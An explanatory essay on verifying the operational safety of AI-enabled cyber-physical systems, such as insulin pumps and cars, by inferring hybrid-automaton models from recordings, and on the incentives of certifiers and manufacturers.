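*Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lamrani, 2020) describes the inference method in detail. The operational model is a hybrid automaton, which combines a few distinct modes with equations for how the system's variables change within each mode. A thermostat is a simple example, where the variable x is the temperature.

| Mode | How the temperature changes | When the mode ends |
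|---|---|---|
| Heater off | dx/dt = −x | x ≤ 70 |
| Heater on | dx/dt = −x + 100 | x ≥ 80 |

The room cools towards 0 when the heater is off and warms towards 100 when it is on. Solving the equations gives ln(80/70), or 0.13 time units, for cooling from 80 to 70 degrees and ln(30/20), or 0.41, for warming up again, so the heater runs about three-quarters of the time. An automaton can also contain resets, which are sudden changes in a variable when the mode changes, such as a jump in the insulin rate.

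The reach set contains every state the system can get into from a given range of starting states. In the thermostat model, a room that starts between 70 and 80 degrees stays within that range. If only temperatures above 85 are dangerous, this proves that the modelled thermostat is safe, without any test runs.

The result depends on details that are easy to leave out, such as how often the thermostat reads the temperature. If it does so only every 0.1 time units, the room may pass 80 degrees just after a reading and warm to 81.9 before the heater stops, or cool to 63.3 before it starts. The reach set is then 63.3 to 81.9 degrees, which is still safe but much wider.

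For realistic equations, computers usually can't calculate the exact reach set, so they calculate a larger one that contains it. If the larger set avoids all dangerous states, so does the exact one. If the larger set includes a dangerous state, the system may or may not be able to reach that state. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS*, point out that this leaves the safety of some uses uncertain, and that even unlikely uses may occur when someone wears a device for years.

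### How to infer a model from recordings

Lamrani's method has four steps:

1. Split the recordings wherever the behaviour seems to change. An early version looks for sudden changes in the slope of the insulin rate. A later version compares the readings in neighbouring time windows, each 20 minutes long for an insulin pump.
2. Group the pieces that follow the same rule into one mode.
3. Fit equations to the data in each mode.
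4. Examine the readings at each switch between modes to find the threshold that triggers it.

The first step often finds too many modes. If someone opens a window while the heater is on, the temperature curve changes shape, and the software may count this as a third mode. When the certifier knows from the specification that there are only two modes, the grouping step removes the extra one. If the window is open often, its effect becomes part of the equation for "heater on", but if it is open only once or twice, the software treats those pieces of the curve as noise.

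### The insulin-pump experiments

In the first experiment, Lamrani simulated a pump and a patient. The pump had three modes.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Mode | Insulin rate in the model's units |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 | Basal | 5 |
| Between 120 and 180 | Braking | 0.5 × glucose + 44.75 |
| 180 or more | Correction bolus | 50 |

The software first split the recording into 11 apparent modes. Several had the same constant insulin rate, and merging them left six. Four of these six followed the same formula, and merging those left three, the correct number. The inferred thresholds were 118.07 and 177.1, each about 1.6% below the specified 120 and 180.

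A delay between readings could explain at most part of these errors. When glucose is falling, the software would detect the switch only after glucose had passed the threshold, so the inferred threshold would be too low. But a delay would make it too high when glucose is rising, and Lamrani reports the same low values for both directions.

The plus sign in the braking formula is probably a misprint. As printed, the formula gives a rate of about 135 just below 180 mg/dL, so the pump would cut insulin to 50 as glucose rose past 180. With a minus sign, the rate would rise from 15.25 to 45.25, which fits between the other two modes. Conformance shows only that a machine does what its manufacturer specified, which may be a mistake. If a pump and its specification both contained the printed formula, the inferred model would agree with the specification and the check would not reveal the error.

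In *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces*, Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta used real glucose readings and meal records collected with the Mayo Clinic. They reduced 12 apparent modes to three, and the inferred and specified reach sets overlapped almost completely. However, they simulated the insulin signals, so the experiment could not show whether the method recovers the rules of a commercial pump.

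Lamrani's dissertation analyzes data from 60 patients who used Medtronic's MiniMed 670G for three months. Without a complete specification, Lamrani inferred six models with two to seven modes each. The most accurate had two modes, one for background insulin and one that begins when the patient announces a meal. Its typical error over five test days was about 0.00008 units of insulin per hour, which is tiny for a pump that may deliver around one unit an hour.

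All six models stayed within Lamrani's error limit of 2%. A good fit therefore did not establish how many modes the pump has, which a certifier needs to know when looking for an undeclared mode. The equations also use the pump's recent insulin rates as inputs, which makes the next rate easier to predict.

### A rule missing from the documents

Lamrani then compared the MiniMed 670G with its specification. The inferred model matched the early recordings but not the later ones. This suggested that the pump was adjusting its own control settings, which the FDA certification documents did not mention. Lamrani later found such a mechanism described in one of the manufacturer's patents. It multiplies the controller's settings by (1 + α) at the end of a time window if certain conditions hold.

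*Operational Data-Driven Feedback for Safety Evaluation of Agent-Based Cyber–Physical Systems* (2020), a journal article on the same method, presents this as detecting an undeclared self-adaptation mechanism. The evidence is weaker than that description suggests, though such a detection would be impressive because finding undeclared behaviour is a main purpose of the game.

To make the model fit, Lamrani let α range from −5 to 15 and found a sequence of values that reproduced one patient's insulin rates over 200 minutes. At 15, the controller would respond 16 times as strongly as before, and at −5 it would give less insulin as glucose rose. A model with this much freedom could also fit data from a pump that does not tune itself.

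Lamrani also had to simulate the controller's internal signals, so simulation errors may have caused part of the mismatch, and the dissertation calls for further investigation. The mismatch was a good reason to question the manufacturer, which is how the game is supposed to proceed, but it was not enough to determine the answer.

### The four verdicts

The certifier compares the inferred reach set with the specified one, which the manufacturer has already shown to be free of dangerous states. Lamrani distinguishes four outcomes. The examples below use a thermostat with a specified range of 70 to 80 degrees, a danger limit of 85, and a possible inference error of two degrees.

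| Inferred reach set | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the whole specified set and avoids danger | 68 to 82 | Safe |
| Covers only part of the specified set and avoids danger | 72 to 79 | Uncertain: the certifier needs more recordings |
| Includes dangerous states, but by no more than the possible error | 70 to 86 | Uncertain: the inference may be wrong |
| Includes dangerous states by more than the possible error | 70 to 90 | Unsafe |

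The thermostat in the first row counts as safe even though it leaves its specified range, because safety and conformance are judged separately here. A certifier might still want to know why the room reaches 82 degrees.

In the workshop experiment with the Mayo Clinic data, the overlap was almost complete but not total, so under a strict reading of the second row the verdict should have been "uncertain". Lamrani and colleagues instead considered the difference so small that it might not need investigation. This seems reasonable, but a certifier would have to set such a tolerance before seeing the results, because a tolerance chosen afterwards could excuse almost any difference.

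To use the last two rows, a certifier needs to know how large the inference error can be. Lamrani measures how well the model predicts the recordings, but leaves the effect of these errors on the reach set to future work. Until that effect is known, a certifier can't reliably tell a dangerous machine from an inaccurate model.

### When the "safe" verdict fails

The "safe" verdict, described as a guarantee, applies to the inferred model. It holds for the machine only if the recordings contain everything relevant the machine can do.

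Suppose a pump has an undeclared rule that makes it deliver a large catch-up dose after its sensor has been disconnected for two hours. Such a dose occurs once in 10,000 patient-days. Recording 60 patients for 90 days provides 5,400 patient-days, so there is a 58% chance that the recordings contain no such dose. In that case, the inferred reach set might fully cover the specified one, and the certifier would declare the pump safe.

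Even a recorded overdose might not help, because the software would probably treat one or two catch-up doses as noise, as it would the open window. In the MiniMed experiment, Lamrani set the grouping step to require about ten examples of a switch before counting it as a separate kind. Collecting ten catch-up doses would take about 100,000 patient-days on average, over 18 times the amount in the example.

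If the inferred model has fewer modes than the specification, Lamrani and colleagues would ask the manufacturer for recordings of the missing ones. This works only for declared modes, because the certifier can't ask for recordings of a mode it doesn't know about. They also suggest using the method to learn how MCAS works on the Boeing 737 MAX, but recordings of normal flights would contain few, if any, activations caused by a faulty sensor.

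Access to more machines would help considerably. If 100,000 people wore the pump, the catch-up dose would occur ten times a day, so the certifier would learn more about it from one day of data from all of them than from three months of data from 60 patients. The certifier would also have to change the software to report rare pieces for someone to examine instead of discarding them.

Another approach is to build a monitor into the pump that can intervene the first time something dangerous happens. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that uses only the sensor readings and the controller's commands. It applies rules about which commands are dangerous in which situations, with limits adjusted to each patient. In simulations with deliberately introduced faults, it prevented hazards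 in 54% of cases. It is useful as an extra layer, but a certifier could hardly accept it as a substitute for finding the fault. It also depends on correct sensor data, so it would not help if the glucose sensor failed.

### Camera-based networks

An insulin pump suits this method unusually well because it receives only one glucose reading every five minutes. A modest colour camera with 1,280 by 720 pixels produces about 2.8 million numbers per image, many times a second. According to the journal article, computation grows with the square of the number of variables, so going from the eight input variables of the MiniMed experiment to 2.8 million would multiply the work per sample by about 120 billion.

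Faster computers would not solve the underlying problem. The method searches for thresholds such as "glucose above 180", but no threshold on the brightness of particular pixels separates pedestrians from lamp posts.

*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that reduces the data before inferring a model. The method first selects the most informative signals, then uses decision trees to divide their values into intervals that correspond to different states of the system. People can read these intervals, and the method could make complicated control software easier to analyse. It still needs signals whose ranges are meaningful, such as speed and temperature but not single pixels.

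A certifier could instead treat the detector's output as the input to the rest of the car. The recordings would then contain entries such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead", followed by the braking command. The method could plausibly use these to recover a rule like Requirement 17, which requires the car to brake when both sensors detect an object and a collision is near. It could also reveal an undeclared delay like the one-second pause in Uber's test car.

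However, this would not check the learned component. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the recording shows an empty road and a car that correctly keeps going, so the inferred model conforms. To notice the error, the certifier would need a separate record of who was on the road, for example from a laser scanner or people who review the video. The game is therefore most useful for the conventional control logic around a network, and certifiers already have ways to examine that logic.

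### Who supplies the recordings

In the game, the certifier may depend on the manufacturer for both the specification and the recordings. Even an honest manufacturer might send mostly tidy data from cooperative patients. A dishonest one could run its specification in a simulator and submit the output as recordings from real use. The inferred model would then match the specification very closely, because the specification had produced the data.

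Recordings from real use offer some protection against a product that detects official tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, if someone other than the manufacturer makes them. Lamrani obtained the MiniMed data through the Mayo Clinic, which is a reasonable approach for medical devices. For cars, the certifier could rent vehicles anonymously or install its own recorders.

The Arizona group has also worked on tests to expose cheating. In the patent application *Framework for Cyber-Physical Interaction Aware Test Case Generation to Identify Operational Changes*, Gupta, Maity and colleagues (2023) describe a system that generates test cases to check whether a machine still behaves as certified. They note that a deviation may come from cheating or ordinary wear. A pump that delivers 5% too little insulin may have undeclared software or a worn motor, and the certifier would respond very differently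 to each.

Telling such causes apart requires examining the system's internals. Another of the group's inventions, which Skysong Innovations also offers for licensing, maps the inferred model onto the control code to explain a discrepancy. This might identify the responsible line of code, but it requires access to the code, which the game was meant to keep secret. The manufacturer could run the analysis itself, but the certifier would then have to trust the manufacturer again.

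Users can also corrupt the data. In their paper on personalised models, Ngabonziza and colleagues mention that patients might manipulate their own sensors to influence the results, and that attackers could disturb sensors with light, sound or electromagnetic signals. Encrypting the connection doesn't help if the reading is already false when it leaves the sensor.

### Unannounced meals

Sometimes the system works as specified but the user does something unexpected. Patients with an automatic insulin pump usually have to announce their meals, and some forget. The pump then gives too little insulin at first, and glucose rises. A certifier who sees only the glucose and insulin records might wrongly blame the pump.

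In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) tried to detect such meals from the records alone. They used snacks that patients had eaten during a clinical study without taking extra insulin. For each patient, they turned glucose and insulin readings into small greyscale images and trained a network to distinguish the hours around a snack from later hours. Only five patients had enough data, with 55 snacks between them.

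The networks were right in 60% to 69% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Even these figures may be too high, because the networks may have been tested on near-copies of their training images. The researchers made between 26 and 30 images per snack and mention a 30% split between training and testing, but they don't say whether they kept each snack's images on the same side of that split.

At roughly this accuracy, most alarms in daily use would be false. Suppose a patient has an unannounced meal in 5% of the periods the network examines, and the network is right 65% of the time whether or not there was a meal. Only about 9% of its alarms would then be correct. So a certifier cannot yet use the group's latest published method to tell deviations caused by the patient from those caused by the pump.

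### What outside assessors gain from being careful

The game also assumes that the certifier wants to find problems. In Europe, many certifiers are private companies that manufacturers choose and pay. *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, by Winau, Kaiser and colleagues, uses game theory to examine whether such companies have a reason to be careful. The paper is about the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, but its model does not depend on the draft's details.

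In the model, an assessor either examines a product properly or issues a "courtesy certificate" without a real check. Some manufacturers always comply with the rules, and others comply only if it pays. With β for the share of careful assessors and α for the share of manufacturers that always comply, the buyer's trust in a certified product is

trust = β + (1 − β) × α

If 60% of assessors are careful and half the manufacturers always comply, trust is 80%. The certificate has value because buyers can't check the product themselves, but for the same reason they can't tell careful assessors from careless ones.

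A single assessor could charge a fee so high that only compliant manufacturers, who are sure to pass, would pay it. This no longer works once several assessors compete on price. Careful examination costs more, so careless assessors can charge less and drive the careful ones out of the market. Buyers then can't learn from a certificate whether a manufacturer is compliant.

Fines and compensation for victims can reverse this. In the model, careless assessment stops paying when

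fee < (1 − α) × (fine + compensation) × chance of discovery

Suppose an assessor charges €50,000, half the manufacturers always comply, and the chance that someone discovers a wrongly issued certificate is 10%. The fine and compensation together must then exceed €1 million. If checks on products in use raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the threshold would fall to €200,000. Recordings from real use could therefore make assessors more careful even if the models inferred from them were too crude to support a verdict on their own.

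Winau and colleagues expect compensation claims to work best when users can see that a product is faulty, and fines to work better when they can't, partly because the money can help pay for official monitoring. Most users of a learned component probably couldn't see a fault, since a driver rarely finds out that the car nearly failed to detect a pedestrian.

The law has not always given victims a clear claim against the assessor. A patient with breast implants made of industrial silicone sued the assessor, TÜV Rheinland, after the manufacturer became insolvent. The European Court of Justice held that the assessor's duties also served to protect patients, but left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court later accepted that such a claim was possible in principle. A manufacturer can sue an assessor for profits lost because of a wrongly refused certificate. Where patients have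 no comparable claim, the assessor has a financial reason to be lenient.

The model leaves out reputation, which probably matters a lot to a large testing company that hopes to stay in business for decades. It also includes no data on how often real assessors issue courtesy certificates. But it shows that adding assessors can make certification worse if buyers can't tell which ones are careful.

### What manufacturers already have to report

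Regulators already require some information from systems in use, but mostly about individual events. American makers of medical devices must generally notify the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. American robotaxi operators must likewise file reports on individual crashes. In contrast, the new UN regulation and the EU's planned AI rules for machinery include monitoring after sale.

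Event reports cover only qualifying events, so they would not have revealed Waymo's trouble with school buses. Similarly, a pump that leaves its users with slightly high glucose after every meal may harm them over many years without causing a reportable incident. In their paper on personalised models, Ngabonziza and colleagues mention several studies, including their own analysis, in which users of automatic pumps had high glucose for a significant amount of time after meals. Continuous recordings can reveal such problems.

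Incident reports can alert a certifier to rare events that Lamrani's software would discard as noise. After a report of an overdose, the certifier could request the pump's recordings from the preceding day and check whether the inferred model would have predicted the dose. If not, either the model lacks a rule that the pump follows or the pump has failed, and the certifier would know which hours to ask the manufacturer about.

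The certifier needs to repeat such a check after every significant software update, because older recordings describe a different product. Lamrani and colleagues do not say how often a certifier should infer a new model. A few days of data might reveal all but the rarest behaviour of a pump with 100,000 users, but if a pump has only 60 users, the manufacturer might release the next version before the certifier has finished checking the current one.
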